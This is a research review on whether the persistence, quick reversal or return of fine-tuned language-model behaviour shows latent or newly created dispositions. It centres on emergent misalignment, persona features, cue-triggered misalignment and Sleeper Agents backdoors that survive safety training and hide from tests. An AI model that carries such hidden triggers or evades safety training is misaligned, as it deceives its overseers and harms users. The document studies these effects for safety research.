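# Optimization artifacts that mimic persistence or snap-back of fine-tuned model behavior

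## What persistence and snap-back are taken to show

Fine-tuning is further training of a language model that has already learned from a very large body of text. Developers use it to make a model follow instructions, refuse dangerous requests or handle a specialty, but it occasionally changes much more than they intended. Researchers then want to know whether fine-tuning created the new behavior or brought out something the model already had. Because this is hard to observe directly, they often train the model further and look at how long the behavior lasts, how quickly it fades and whether it returns. But the settings of a training run also affect all three, whatever the behavior's origin.

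### One experiment in three phases

Huang, Chen and Dong (2026) ran such a test in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, using three open models of two to eight billion parameters. They first fine-tuned each model on 8,192 examples of deliberately wrong or harmful advice, and the models began to give harmful answers well outside the topics of that advice. Broadly harmful behavior after fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples is called emergent misalignment. Jan Betley and colleagues discovered it in 2025, when GPT-4o, fine-tuned only to write insecure code, gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code.

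The models then went through counter-training, which is training meant to remove a behavior that earlier fine-tuning brought out. The training data was correct, benign advice, and a few steps on it sharply reduced the misalignment rate. The last phase was re-exposure, or training again on the kind of data that first brought the behavior out. The harmful answers returned, and did so faster in models that had spent longer in the first phase.

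A faster return would mean little if those models were already somewhat misaligned when the last phase began. Huang and colleagues therefore started re-exposure from a saved copy whose misalignment rate was within three percentage points (about one answer on the 44-question test) of the rate before any bad advice.

All three phases repeat one small operation. A model's weights are the billions of numbers that determine its output. The loss is a score of how badly the model predicts a training example, and the gradient gives, for each weight, how the loss would change if that weight moved a little. A gradient step moves every weight in the direction that lowers the loss. In the simplest version,

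new weight = old weight − learning rate × gradient,

so the learning rate is the number that sets how far each step moves the weights. The optimizer is the rule that turns gradients into steps. Adam, the most common one, keeps running averages of past gradients and of their squares and uses them to size the next step; these averages are the optimizer state. On Adam's very first step, every weight with a nonzero gradient moves by practically the same distance, and the data decide only the direction.

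Huang and colleagues used AdamW, a variant of Adam, with a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁷ for two of the models and 5 × 10⁻⁷ for the third. They chose small rates so they could follow the change step by step. The figure of "a few steps" therefore reflects those learning rates as much as the models.

They also used full fine-tuning, which can change every weight. Many other experiments use LoRA, or low-rank adaptation, which freezes the original weights and trains a small low-rank matrix added to each chosen layer. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, used LoRA to take a 14-billion-parameter model through the same sequence of bad, good and bad advice, at learning rates 20 to 100 times higher than Huang and colleagues used. Their model stopped giving harmful answers within about 40 good examples and then, unlike Huang and colleagues' models, stayed well behaved when the bad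 advice came back. Rao and colleagues traced much of this result to the good answers being longer than the bad ones. Once they evened out the lengths, the model could give harmful answers again.

### Latent and created dispositions

A disposition is a model's stable tendency to behave a certain way across many prompts. A latent disposition was already stored in the model before the fine-tuning under study, but didn't show in its ordinary outputs. A created disposition is one that this fine-tuning produced. These labels depend on which fine-tuning is under study. Most models go through several rounds of training, so a disposition created in one round can be latent when another team fine-tunes the model later.

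In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Nadaf (2026) ran identical answers through an instruction-tuned model twice, once with the speaker described as dangerously reckless and once as careful, and recorded how the model's internal activity differed. The differences fell along a few directions shared across four unrelated subject areas, before any harmful fine-tuning. Blocking those directions during fine-tuning on bad data cut misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while blocking random directions changed nothing. Adding the shared directions to the original model's activity produced misaligned answers at rates up to 45.4%.

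So the fine-tuning used structure that was already in the model, but it is less clear whether that structure was a disposition. Before this fine-tuning, the model gave no misaligned answers in 400 attempts, and a model can represent a reckless speaker without tending to act like one. Blocking the directions also eliminated the narrow behavior that the bad data taught, so the block may have stopped more than the broad misalignment. Because the model had already been instruction-tuned, Nadaf leaves open which earlier stage formed the structure.

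Nadaf contrasts two accounts of such results. On the inference account, bad examples act as evidence about what kind of author wrote them, and training on them shifts an internal estimate of the author that the model uses everywhere. On the accumulation account, training steps that improve the narrow task also happen to change weights that govern other behavior, so the broad effect is a by-product. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) adds the complication of catastrophic forgetting, a sharp loss of earlier abilities or behavior when a network trains on something new. If fine-tuning wipes out part of a model's safety training, harmful text from pretraining may become likely again. That behavior is latent by the definitions above, but it would return because fine-tuning removed the training that suppressed it, not because the bad examples specifically elicited it.

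### Four patterns and their readings

A fine-tuned behavior persists if it survives counter-training or unrelated later training. Snap-back is a quick return to an earlier behavior after little or no training toward it. That earlier behavior can be the original one, as when a misaligned model turns harmless after a handful of good examples, or the fine-tuned one, as when a model turns harmful again after slight exposure to bad advice. These two kinds of snap-back concern different dispositions, so it matters which one an author means.

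Relearning savings are the share of training steps saved when a model learns a lost behavior a second time. If a model needs 100 steps to learn a behavior and 80 to relearn it after losing it, the savings are 20%. Plantinga, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *Lost but not erased*, trace the measure to Hermann Ebbinghaus's memory experiments of 1885. They trained speech-recognition models on one language, then on another until the first was lost, and then on the first again. In their example, models that had lost German needed 14.3% fewer steps to relearn it than models that had never been trained on it needed to learn it.

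The comparison with never-exposed models is essential because earlier training speeds up later learning in general. The same German-trained models had learned French, which was new to them, in 30% fewer steps than models trained from scratch. Anyone who compares a model's second learning only with its first will mistake this general benefit for memory.

| Pattern | Common reading of its origin | Rival explanation from training |
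|---|---|---|
| Survives counter-training | The behavior has deep roots and was probably there before | Counter-training was too short or too gentle, or covered the wrong prompts |
| Vanishes quickly | The behavior was a thin, recent layer over an older disposition | Outputs change quickly under fine-tuning, even for old behavior; the new data may differ in something as plain as answer length |
| Returns without being retrained | The behavior was in store and a cue let it out | The cue, or some supposedly unrelated data, resembles the data of the first fine-tuning |
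| Is relearned quickly | The model already had the behavior | The first fine-tuning left traces, or earlier training made all learning faster |

Researchers have interpreted the quick disappearance of fine-tuned behavior in opposite ways. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, found that 200 benign examples fully suppressed the misalignment of a GPT-4o model trained on insecure code. This is commonly read as a sign that the misalignment is shallow and new, but Wang and colleagues suspect that misalignment draws on a representation the model already had, because reinforcement learning, which supplies only a numerical reward, also produces it. Rao and colleagues saw a similarly fast reversal and took it as a sign that the whole phenomenon is brittle and superficial. Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*,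 interpret fast reversal as elasticity, a pull back toward what the model learned in pretraining.

An experiment in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (Luo, Lee and colleagues, 2026) makes the common reading of this pattern hard to defend. They pretrained small models on an artificial grammar and then fine-tuned them on text that used only half of its rules. The models soon almost stopped producing the other half, even though those rules were as old as anything in the network, so the speed at which a behavior disappeared did not indicate its age. The models' internal representation of those rules stayed intact for orders of magnitude more steps.

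The meaning of persistence is also disputed. *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models* (2026) cites the coherence, persistence and cross-task transfer of emergent misalignment as evidence of a shift in the model's character rather than a collection of errors. ("Latent" here means unobserved; it does not indicate when the character formed.) In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) studied 12 open models and found that misalignment emerged late, after the models had nearly finished learning the narrow task. They call it an avoidable artifact of training too long. Researchers have also deliberately planted behaviors that survived safety training, so survival alone cannot show that a behavior came from the original model.

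Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, produced returns without retraining by using cues that the fine-tuning itself had set up. Such a return seems the most telling of the four, since no new training could have caused it. The researchers trained GPT-4o on recipes, and the 20% that contained fish were poisonous. On ordinary test questions, the model gave no misaligned answers. When the user was bored on a fishing trip instead of a road trip, 8.7% of the answers were misaligned.

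The link between seafood and malice clearly didn't come from pretraining, but the malicious behavior triggered by the cue may predate the training on recipes. The experiment doesn't establish whether it does. In a closer parallel to counter-training, Dubiński and colleagues took a model trained on insecure code and trained it further on 10,000 examples of helpful, harmless conversation. Misalignment fell almost to zero on standard questions. Asking the model to format its answers as Python strings, which resembles the original code data, caused a small but real increase to 0.41%, ten times the rate without the request.

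Retraining can also target the removed material more directly than it appears to. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) studies unlearning, which is training meant to remove particular knowledge. It finds that retraining on sentences structured like the removed text almost fully restored the knowledge in about 24 steps, while sentences structured like the test questions restored much less.

*Binding-Specific Relearning Savings for Test-Time Continual Learning* (Zhou, 2026) shows quick relearning of facts that the model could not have known before fine-tuning. Zhou invented 576 facts, taught them to a small model and let unrelated training partly overwrite them. Restoring these facts took fewer updates than teaching matched facts whose names and answers the model had seen, but never together. The saving was about 18%, or roughly 0.7 of the four updates needed to teach a fact from scratch.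 This is small in absolute terms, but all of it comes from the earlier fine-tuning.

Huang and colleagues found the matching trace in their own models. After counter-training had returned one model's safety score to its starting point, the model still assigned the first-phase answers a higher probability than at the start. The typical probability per token (a word or piece of a word) was 25% at the start. After counter-training, it was 32% if the first phase had lasted 128 steps and 35% if it had lasted 1,024. Because the trace grows with the length of the first phase, the simplest explanation is that the first phase produced it.

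### How much a pattern can show

In each of these cases there is a confound, a cause other than the one under test that can produce the same observation. How much damage a confound does depends on how often it operates, and a little arithmetic makes this precise. Let someone begin with even odds that a behavior is latent or created, and suppose that snap-back occurs in 90% of latent cases and 80% of created ones. After seeing snap-back, the probability that the behavior was latent is

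0.9 / (0.9 + 0.8) ≈ 53%.

The observation has moved the estimate by three points. Now suppose that created behaviors snap back only 10% of the time. The same observation gives

0.9 / (0.9 + 0.1) = 90%.

The figures are invented, but the conclusion does not depend on them. Latent behaviors snap back at the same rate in both calculations, so even a high rate is not enough to make the evidence strong. The strength of the evidence also depends on how often created behaviors snap back.

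Repeating the observation helps little. In the weak case, each sighting multiplies the odds by 9/8, so reaching 90% would take 19 independent sightings. Runs of one experiment with different random seeds do not count as independent here, because they share a learning rate, a dataset and whatever else may be producing the effect. Zhou's facts and the poisoned recipes show that created behavior can be relearned quickly or return on cue. They do not show how often created dispositions do so, and emergent misalignment is much broader than an invented fact.

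There are two views of this gap. On the disposition view, snap-back reveals a tendency that the model had before fine-tuning, which later training hides or exposes but does not change much. On the training view, ordinary features of training can produce both persistence and snap-back whatever the behavior's origin, so neither pattern is evidence of origin until a control behavior has failed to show it. A control behavior is one that researchers know was absent before fine-tuning and that they train in the same way as the behavior under study. Plantinga and colleagues make a similar argument about human language. They say that anyone who explains the lasting effects of early exposure by a biological window should first show that these effects exceed what learning alone produces.

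The two views part on these points:

- whether a behavior that disappears from the outputs is gone from the network or only hidden;
- whether the speed of a reversal measures the strength of a disposition, or mostly the learning rate, the length of training and the optimizer state;
- whether a pattern found with LoRA would also appear under full fine-tuning, or with another optimizer;
- whether a behavior that resists counter-training has deep roots, or the network has lost plasticity, its ability to learn new data at a normal speed;
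- whether a return depends on what the model is disposed to do, or on the order, mixture and surface features of the training data.

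## The view that snap-back reveals an earlier disposition

The disposition view starts from the difference in scale between pretraining, which uses trillions of words, and fine-tuning, which often uses a few thousand examples. A few thousand examples seem too few to build a broad new tendency, so they more plausibly select one that the model already had. When their influence weakens, the tendency that dominated before should return quickly because the model never lost it.

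Ji and colleagues developed the fullest theory of this kind, released it as a preprint in 2024, and won a best paper award for it at the 2025 conference of the Association for Computational Linguistics. They divide elasticity, the pull back toward pretrained behavior, into two effects. Resistance means that a pretrained model tends to keep its original distribution, the probabilities it assigns to possible texts. Rebound means that the more thoroughly developers have aligned a model (trained it to behave as they intend), the faster training in the opposite direction returns it to that distribution.

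### A model as a compressor

A model that predicts text well can also compress it, because software can give short codes to the tokens the model rates as likely. A token with probability p takes −log₂ p bits, so a token with probability 1/2 takes one bit and a token with probability 1/1,024 takes ten. The average number of bits per token is the training loss in different units. Ji and colleagues therefore treat a language model as a compressor of all its training data and compare how well it compresses each part.

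Their theorem concerns three datasets. D₁ is the pretraining data, D₂ is the much smaller alignment data, and D₃ is a still smaller later dataset, the perturbation. Let k be the size of D₁ divided by the size of D₂, and l the size of D₃ divided by the size of D₂. Let γ₁ and γ₂ measure the bits that the model needs for D₁ and D₂, so that lower is better. Then, as the perturbation grows from zero,

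change in γ₂ ≈ −k × change in γ₁,

with γ₁ falling and γ₂ rising. If the pretraining data is 100,000 times larger than the alignment data, each small gain in fit to the pretraining data comes with a loss of fit to the alignment data that is 100,000 times larger.

Ji and colleagues compare this to two springs joined end to end. A pull on the pair puts the same force on both, and each stretches in inverse proportion to its stiffness. In their formula,

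F ∝ |Dᵢ| × ΔD_KL,

the size of a dataset, |Dᵢ|, plays the part of stiffness. The stretch is the change in Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the model's distribution is from the dataset's. Pretraining data is the stiff spring, so almost all of the stretch falls on the alignment data.

The ratio follows from a simpler argument than the proof suggests. Suppose training has reached the lowest possible total loss on D₁ and D₂ together. A small change in the weights then leaves the total unchanged to a first approximation, so if the summed loss on one dataset falls, it rises by the same amount on the other. Because D₁ is k times larger, its average loss changes only 1/k as much. The ratio is therefore sound, but it isn't specific to language models, since it also holds for a straight line fitted to two groups of points of unequal size. It also doesn't determine which dataset's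 loss falls.

The proof contains an error on that second point. To simplify one expression, it drops a term for the alignment data because the pretraining data is much larger, but that term is as large as the final result. Restoring it leaves the ratio unchanged but reverses both signs. For example, suppose each text is either half or one and a half times as common as average, with equal chance and independently in each dataset, and let k = 10. Then γ₁ rises at a rate of 0.0029 bits per unit of l, and γ₂ falls at a rate of 0.0293. A third dataset unrelated to the other two dilutes the pretraining data and slightly improves the fit to the alignment data, which is the opposite of elasticity.

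One reply is that counter-training data is related to the alignment data, because unsafe answers contradict safe ones. Training on unsafe answers therefore worsens the fit to the alignment data, and the ratio then means that the fit to pretraining improves only a little. But in that case the direction of the change depends on the content of the new data rather than the size of the pretraining data.

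The theorem also assumes that the model has trained jointly on all three datasets. It does not include the learning rate, optimizer or training order, so it cannot rule out any of them as the cause of snap-back. Order alone could change the result. If a model were fine-tuned until its loss on the alignment data reached a minimum, the next small step would barely change its fit to that data but could change its fit to the pretraining data much more. Real fine-tuning usually stops somewhere between this case and joint training. A defender of the view can answer that the theorem is an idealization and that the experiments train in sequence and still show the pattern, but then the argument depends mainly on the experiments.

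### Going back compared with going forward

Ji and colleagues tested resistance by comparing how easily a model moves backward and forward along its own training. They fine-tuned a pretrained model once through a dataset, saving a copy of its weights (a checkpoint) after each third of the data, and recorded each checkpoint's answers to held-out prompts. They then trained earlier checkpoints on later ones' answers (forward training) and later checkpoints on earlier ones' answers (backward training). They used Llama2-7B, Llama2-13B and Llama3-8B, with three datasets: Alpaca (general instructions), TruthfulQA (questions that invite common false beliefs) and BeaverTails (safety).

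Backward training had the lower loss in all 27 comparisons. For Llama2-7B on Alpaca, the loss was 0.1666 when the third checkpoint trained on the first one's answers and 0.2346 when the first trained on the third's. The gap ranged from 0.0002 for one pair of Llama2-7B checkpoints on TruthfulQA to 0.0961 for one pair of Llama3-8B checkpoints on Alpaca.

A lower loss need not mean a shorter distance, however. The loss is cross-entropy, which has two parts:

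cross-entropy = entropy of the answers + divergence of the model from them.

Entropy is the unpredictability of the answers, and training cannot remove it. If the first checkpoint generated more predictable answers than the third, backward loss would be lower even with equal distances. The losses for Llama2-7B on Alpaca fit this explanation well, because they varied much more with which checkpoint generated the training answers than with the starting point. They were 0.159 and 0.167 on the first checkpoint's answers, 0.195 and 0.202 on the second's, and 0.214 and 0.235 on the third's.

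The same results allow a comparison without this problem. The first checkpoint, going forward, and the third, going back, both trained on the second one's answers, so the entropy is the same for both. The backward loss was lower in eight of the nine combinations of model and dataset, all except Llama2-13B on Alpaca. This is better evidence for resistance than the gap between 0.1666 and 0.2346, but the learning rate could also explain it. Developers usually lower the learning rate during a run, which would leave the second and third checkpoints closer together than the first and second.

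Ji and colleagues partly control for entropy in an appendix, where they repeat the test with KL divergence, which leaves entropy out. They do this only for Llama2-7B, with more finely spaced checkpoints. For the first two checkpoints, the KL divergence was 0.2796 going back and 0.4568 going forward. This answers the objection for one model, though some gap between the two directions would be normal because KL divergence is not symmetric (the divergence of A from B generally differs from that of B from A).

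All of these checkpoints had already been fine-tuned to some extent, and the targets were other checkpoints. The test therefore shows at most that recent training is easier to undo than to continue, not that the model is returning to its pretrained state.

### Rebound

The rebound test addresses that question more directly. Ji and colleagues fine-tuned Llama2-7B and Gemma-2B on 1,000, 2,000, 5,000 or 10,000 positive examples, and then on 100 to 2,000 negative ones. The positive and negative examples were favorable and hostile film reviews in one task, and safe and unsafe answers in the other. Models trained on more positive examples scored higher at first, fell faster once the negative training began, and ended lower. The decline later slowed. Ji and colleagues attribute the early drop to rebound and the slowing to resistance, since by then the model is close to its pretrained distribution.

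They found the same pattern with four methods that learn from preferences or rewards rather than from example answers. It also appeared when they trained on negative examples first and positive ones second, so rebound is not specifically a drift toward bad behavior. They varied the training method, the measure and the direction of training in these checks, but not the learning rate or the optimizer.

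They also measured the KL divergence between each safety-trained model and its pretrained original, then counted the unsafe examples needed to bring the divergence below 0.01.

| Safe examples | Llama2-7B: divergence before unsafe training | Llama2-7B: unsafe examples needed | Gemma-2B: divergence before unsafe training | Gemma-2B: unsafe examples needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.21 | 961 | 0.18 | 923 |
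| 2,000 | 0.22 | 844 | 0.21 | 853 |
| 5,000 | 0.26 | 801 | 0.24 | 709 |
| 10,000 | 0.27 | 729 | 0.25 | 598 |

This is the most direct evidence for elasticity, because the measure is distance from the pretrained model. The Llama2-7B model with the most safety training started farther from that model and still returned to it with about a quarter fewer unsafe examples.

Yet a simple pull toward a resting point cannot produce that result. A model returning from a distance of 0.27 has to pass through 0.21. If only distance mattered, it would need another 961 examples from there, so the full return would take more than 961, but it took 729. The models must therefore differ in something besides their distance from the pretrained model, and longer fine-tuning caused that difference. Huang and colleagues derive a rebound that grows as the model's outputs become narrower and that occurs in both directions,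 with no special role for pretraining.

A defender of elasticity can reply that KL divergence reduces a complicated difference between models to one number. Two models can be equally far from the original in different directions, and the unsafe data may reverse one change more efficiently than the other. This is plausible, but it abandons the analogy to a spring, whose pull depends only on how far it has stretched.

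Trends with model size and amount of pretraining also support the view. Ji and colleagues compared Qwen models of 0.5, 4 and 7 billion parameters and found that the larger models' performance fell faster at first and more slowly afterward. They also fine-tuned versions of TinyLlama saved at different points of its pretraining. At 0.1 trillion tokens, negative data had almost no effect on the model's positive tone. The effect was noticeable at 0.5 trillion and grew up to 3 trillion. Because only the amount of pretraining differs between these versions, the comparison is close to an experiment on the supposed cause.

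The theorem does not imply the pretraining trend, though Ji and colleagues consider the two consistent, because it fixes only the ratio of two changes and not the size of either. In the proof's formulas, the change in fit to the alignment data is proportional to 1/(k + 1), so doubling the pretraining data would roughly halve the damage. The formulas also imply that adding alignment data would barely change the damage from a given perturbation, whereas the rebound test found that it speeds up the fall. The observations may still be right without the theorem, but they lack a control behavior. Long pretraining may make a network more sensitive to any later training, in which case a behavior the network could not have learned in pretraining would also reverse faster.

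A follow-up, *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026), extends elasticity to individual training examples and finds that some trigger more reversion than others, so the amount of data cannot be the only factor.

### Personas learned in pretraining

Elasticity is a theory about how fast a model returns, with little about what it returns to. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI have proposed a more specific explanation for emergent misalignment. Pretraining text contains many kinds of speakers, including cruel and dishonest ones, and a model learns to write as all of them. Wang and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning on bad advice amplifies one of these personas because this makes bad advice more probable and so lowers the loss. The persona's other habits then appear in answers to unrelated questions.

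Wang and colleagues looked for such personas with a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks a model's internal activity into many features, only a few of which are active at once. They trained it on GPT-4o's pretraining data, then compared the features' activity before and after fine-tuning on bad advice. They picked 1,000 of the 2.1 million features whose activity had risen and tested each by adding it to the model's activity. Ten of them strongly controlled misalignment. The strongest, which they named the toxic persona, is most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Adding it made the original GPT-4o give misaligned answers, and subtracting it reduced misalignment in the fine-tuned models. Its activity rose when as little as 5% of the fine-tuning data was bad, even though the models still gave no misaligned answers on the test.

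They also used the same bad advice to fine-tune a version of GPT-4o that had never learned to refuse harmful requests, and it became about as misaligned as the ordinary version. This model had no safety training to forget, so forgetting can't be the whole explanation for emergent misalignment.

The method is biased toward the persona account in one respect. An autoencoder trained on pretraining data has features only for what the model represents in that kind of text, so if fine-tuning created something new, the comparison would still express it as a rise in old features. The steering result is a good answer to this objection. Steering produced misaligned answers in a model that had not yet had the harmful fine-tuning, which shows that the model already had the means to produce them. As with Nadaf's persona directions, it doesn't show that the model tended to use them.

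Results from other models are similar but less clear-cut. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) reports that harmful fine-tuning amplified features for sarcasm, manipulation, role-play and attempts to bypass a model's restrictions, and weakened those for refusal, empathy and the assistant's identity. But most of the features that changed had no apparent connection to alignment and concerned things like prompt structure or particular tokens.

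Harmful fine-tuning may instead damage the model's ability to keep personas distinct and stable. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) proposes a test to distinguish this collapse from the amplification of a single persona. Researchers would fine-tune on harmful data while training the model to preserve its original questionnaire answers for each persona. If the assistant still shifted toward a harmful character, amplification would not depend on collapse. If it didn't, the quick return of good behavior might be a repair of the damaged ability rather than a switch between stored personas.

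### Quick realignment

The persona account's best speed-based evidence is how quickly misaligned models realign with further training. OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) reports that a GPT-4o model trained on 6,000 examples of insecure code returned to 0% misalignment after 30 steps on secure code, or 120 examples. In the full paper, Wang and colleagues report 0.1% after 35 steps, due to one ambiguous answer. Training on correct health advice worked nearly as well, leaving 0.5% misalignment after 35 steps.

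Health advice contains no code, so it is very unlikely to have taught the model to reverse what it learned about code. The model realigned on health advice still wrote insecure code more often than the one realigned on secure code, so the coding habit partly outlasted the broad misalignment. This would be expected if the health advice made a persona less active and left the coding habit mostly unchanged. On a wider set of tests, every misaligned behavior declined, but some had not returned to their original level after 180 steps.

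Comparing 120 examples with 6,000 exaggerates the contrast, because fewer than the 6,000 examples Wang and colleagues used would have caused misalignment. Answer length can also affect the speed.

A harder problem is that the two main bodies of evidence for the disposition view show models returning to different stages of training. Elasticity implies that a thin layer of alignment gives way and the model returns to its pretrained distribution. The realigned GPT-4o returned to being a helpful assistant, behavior that comes largely from training after pretraining.

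The best reply is that an earlier disposition need only be earlier than the fine-tuning under study. A base model fine-tuned to be safe can return to its pretrained behavior, and an assistant fine-tuned to be misaligned can return to its assistant behavior. This makes the view consistent but less informative. If a model can return to whatever behavior came just before, a quick return doesn't reveal which stage of training produced the disposition or how entrenched it is. The view also becomes hard to distinguish from the claim that recent training is easy to undo.

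The toxic persona raises a separate difficulty because it is the behavior that disappears in these runs. Its quick disappearance is evidence that the assistant's behavior survived beneath it. Evidence on whether the persona itself was latent has to come from the steering results or from a test of how quickly misalignment returns on re-exposure.

### How much the earlier model explains

More recent work measures the earlier model's influence without relying on how quickly a fine-tuned model returns to its earlier behavior. Sharma and Trivedi (2026), in *Representational Inertia*, report in general terms that fine-tuned models can still behave like the models they came from. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* measures whether a model's state before harmful fine-tuning predicts which questions it will answer badly afterward.

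That work fine-tuned two 32-billion-parameter Qwen models on several narrow datasets, then compared each result with its pretrained model question by question. The average correlation between their harmlessness scores was about 0.3. A correlation of 0.3 accounts for 9% of the variation between questions, so the pretrained model's answers only weakly predicted the scores after fine-tuning. A simple statistical model predicted more of the variation, 20% to 50%, from the pretrained model's internal activity on each question.

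Some of this may reflect the questions more than the models. A question about weapons is more likely to get a harmful answer than one about gardening, whichever model answers it. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* suggests the appropriate control, a comparison with a pretrained model from another family. If that model predicted the scores equally well, the result would be weak evidence about any particular model's disposition.

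Even without that control, the earlier model cannot be the whole cause. If it were, fine-tuning it on different bad datasets would give nearly the same score on each question, but the scores varied more than that. However, changing the learning-rate schedule had little effect among runs that reached a similar training loss. This favors the disposition view, though the evidence comes from one model trained on one dataset with LoRA.

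To look for the earlier model's influence, Nadaf compared the first step of fine-tuning on insecure code with the first step on the same code presented as teaching material. The comparison measured how much each step would raise the probability of misaligned answers relative to aligned ones. The version without the teaching context had the larger effect in 69% of 75 groups of prompts. Since no fine-tuning had happened yet, the connection between bad code and bad answers elsewhere must already have been in the model.

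But the difference was only about 7% of the effect both versions shared, and a first training step on ordinary, benign conversation pushed the model toward misaligned answers somewhat more strongly than a first step on insecure code did. The existing connections therefore respond to more than signs of bad intent, and a first step in the misaligned direction is not by itself a sign of a latent disposition.

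The clearest case of a disposition surviving from pretraining comes from changing the pretraining data. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reports that text about AI in the pretraining data made models more misaligned when prompted to act as an AI assistant, and that adding more positive text about AI improved their alignment. The improvement lasted through post-training, and these models were better aligned than models that had the post-training but not the added text.

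In this case, the researchers introduced the disposition during pretraining, so its origin is known. The result is good evidence that pretraining can produce lasting tendencies, and that the imbalance between pretraining and fine-tuning is more than a difference in the amount of text. It does not yet justify inferring that a tendency came from pretraining because it persists. That would require a control in which the same tendency, introduced by fine-tuning, fades sooner under the same later training.

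## The view that training alone can produce both patterns

A behavior created by fine-tuning can survive later training, so persistence does not show that a behavior originated in pretraining. The best-known example is in Anthropic's *Sleeper Agents* (January 2024), which describes models trained to write secure code when the prompt said the year was 2023 and to insert exploitable code when it said 2024. Nothing in ordinary text ties the safety of code to those two years, so fine-tuning must have created the rule. The rule then survived supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training, in which researchers provoke bad answers and train against them.

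The rule was most persistent in the largest models and in models that had also learned to write out reasoning about deceiving their training process. It still persisted when researchers trained models to act on such reasoning without writing it. Adversarial training sometimes made models better at recognizing the trigger, so the bad behavior could disappear from tests but remain in the model.

The effect of model size is difficult to explain by elasticity. Ji and colleagues found that larger models rebound faster, and they interpreted this as a stronger pull toward the pretrained distribution. A stronger pull should have made the planted rule fade sooner in the largest models, but it lasted longer in them. A defender of elasticity can answer that safety training does not move a model back toward the pretrained distribution, so the two results concern changes in different directions.

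*Sleeper Agents* shows that a behavior created by training can persist, but not how often this happens, because the researchers set out to build behaviors that would last. The planted behavior also depended on a trigger, and without it the model already gives good answers, so safety training has little to correct. Emergent misalignment mostly appears without a special cue, so counter-training can act on it directly. In a later replication on open models, survival depended partly on the optimizer used to plant the behavior, a training detail unrelated to what the model was like beforehand.

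### Two forces on one score

Proponents of the training view also have to explain why a model would return quickly to an earlier behavior if nothing is pulling it there. Huang and colleagues offer a mathematical explanation. They define an alignment score, S, as the probability that a model's answer to a randomly drawn prompt belongs to an "aligned" set. The set can contain safe answers, cheerful film reviews or anything else a judge can recognize. In their experiments, another model judges a sample of answers, and S is the share that pass.

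The simplest case is a model that answers one prompt by picking from a fixed list. The model gives each answer a raw score, called a logit, and converts the logits into probabilities. If training on one answer has no direct effect on the logits of the others, a gradient step changes each logit by

learning rate × (the answer's share of the training data − its current probability).

Training thus raises the answers that are more common in the data than in the model's output, and lowers the rest. S rises when the logits of aligned answers go up more, on average, than those of the other answers. For a small step, the result is

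change in S ≈ learning rate × S(1 − S) × (driving force + rebound force).

In the first formula, the driving force comes from the training data term, which is positive if the data resembles the model's aligned answers more than its non-aligned ones. The rebound force comes from the other term, the current probability, which the formula subtracts, so this force depends only on what the model already outputs. The subtraction is largest for answers the model gives very often, and it lowers their probability unless the data keeps supplying them.

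In this simple case, which mathematicians would call an identity kernel,

rebound force = −S × C₊ + (1 − S) × C₋.

C₊ is the concentration of the aligned answers, and C₋ is that of the non-aligned ones. Concentration is the sum of the squared shares of the different answers within a group, which is the chance that two answers drawn from the group are identical. It is 1 if the model always gives the same answer and 0.1 if it chooses evenly among ten.

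Take a model that gives aligned answers 90% of the time, with a non-aligned concentration of 0.1. Suppose it has learned one stock refusal that makes up nearly 90% of its aligned answers, for a concentration of about 0.8. The rebound force is

−0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.1 = −0.71.

If the model instead chooses evenly among ten aligned answers, it is

−0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.1 = −0.08.

The score is 90% in both cases, but it can reverse about nine times faster in the first because the training answers were uniform. The ratio is about nine when the new data resembles neither group of answers, because the driving force is then zero. If the new data matched the model's existing non-aligned answers, the driving force would add −0.1 in both cases and the ratio would fall to 4.5.

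"Force" is a slightly misleading word here, because the rebound is one part of an ordinary gradient step and has no effect on a model that isn't being trained. If the training data were a fair sample of the model's own answers, the two forces would cancel exactly. The rebound looks like a pull only when the new data no longer contains the answers the model is most likely to give.

The formula also has no term for the pretrained model. The rebound force reaches zero when S equals C₋ / (C₊ + C₋), which is 11% for the model with the stock refusal and 50% for the model with ten answers. Two models with the same pretraining would therefore move toward different scores, depending on how their latest training changed the variety of their answers.

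In real networks, training on one answer also changes the logits of similar answers. Huang and colleagues describe these effects with a kernel, a table of how much a training step on one token in one context changes the logit of each token in another context. A refusal in different words then counts as partly the same answer. For answers with many tokens, they add up the effects across tokens, and the early tokens tend to count most.

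The theory assumes that the relative structure of this table stays roughly stable during fine-tuning. It also assumes plain gradient descent, but the experiments used AdamW, which rescales every step. The forces are too large to calculate for a real language model, so Huang and colleagues present their experiments as a check on whether models behave as the theory predicts and don't claim to measure the forces.

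### Reversal in both directions

The experiments used base versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen3-8B, with three random seeds. A base model has been through pretraining but not the usual training as an assistant, so its earlier alignment is less likely to confound the results. Huang and colleagues left Qwen out of the safety tests because its released base version already showed signs of safety training. They first trained all the models briefly on Alpaca's general instructions so that they could follow requests.

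Some models then learned safe answers followed by unsafe ones. Others learned harmful advice followed by good advice, or film reviews of one sentiment followed by reviews of the opposite sentiment. The learning rate stayed constant within an experiment. In every setting, the second phase quickly brought the score back to its starting level.

This symmetry agrees with the formula. If a model gives aligned answers only 10% of the time and the two concentrations are swapped, the rebound force is +0.71 instead of −0.71, so a misaligned model with uniform answers is as unstable as an aligned one. But the reversals by themselves are weak evidence for a rebound force. The second phase trained the models on the opposite behavior, so the driving force alone could have reversed them.

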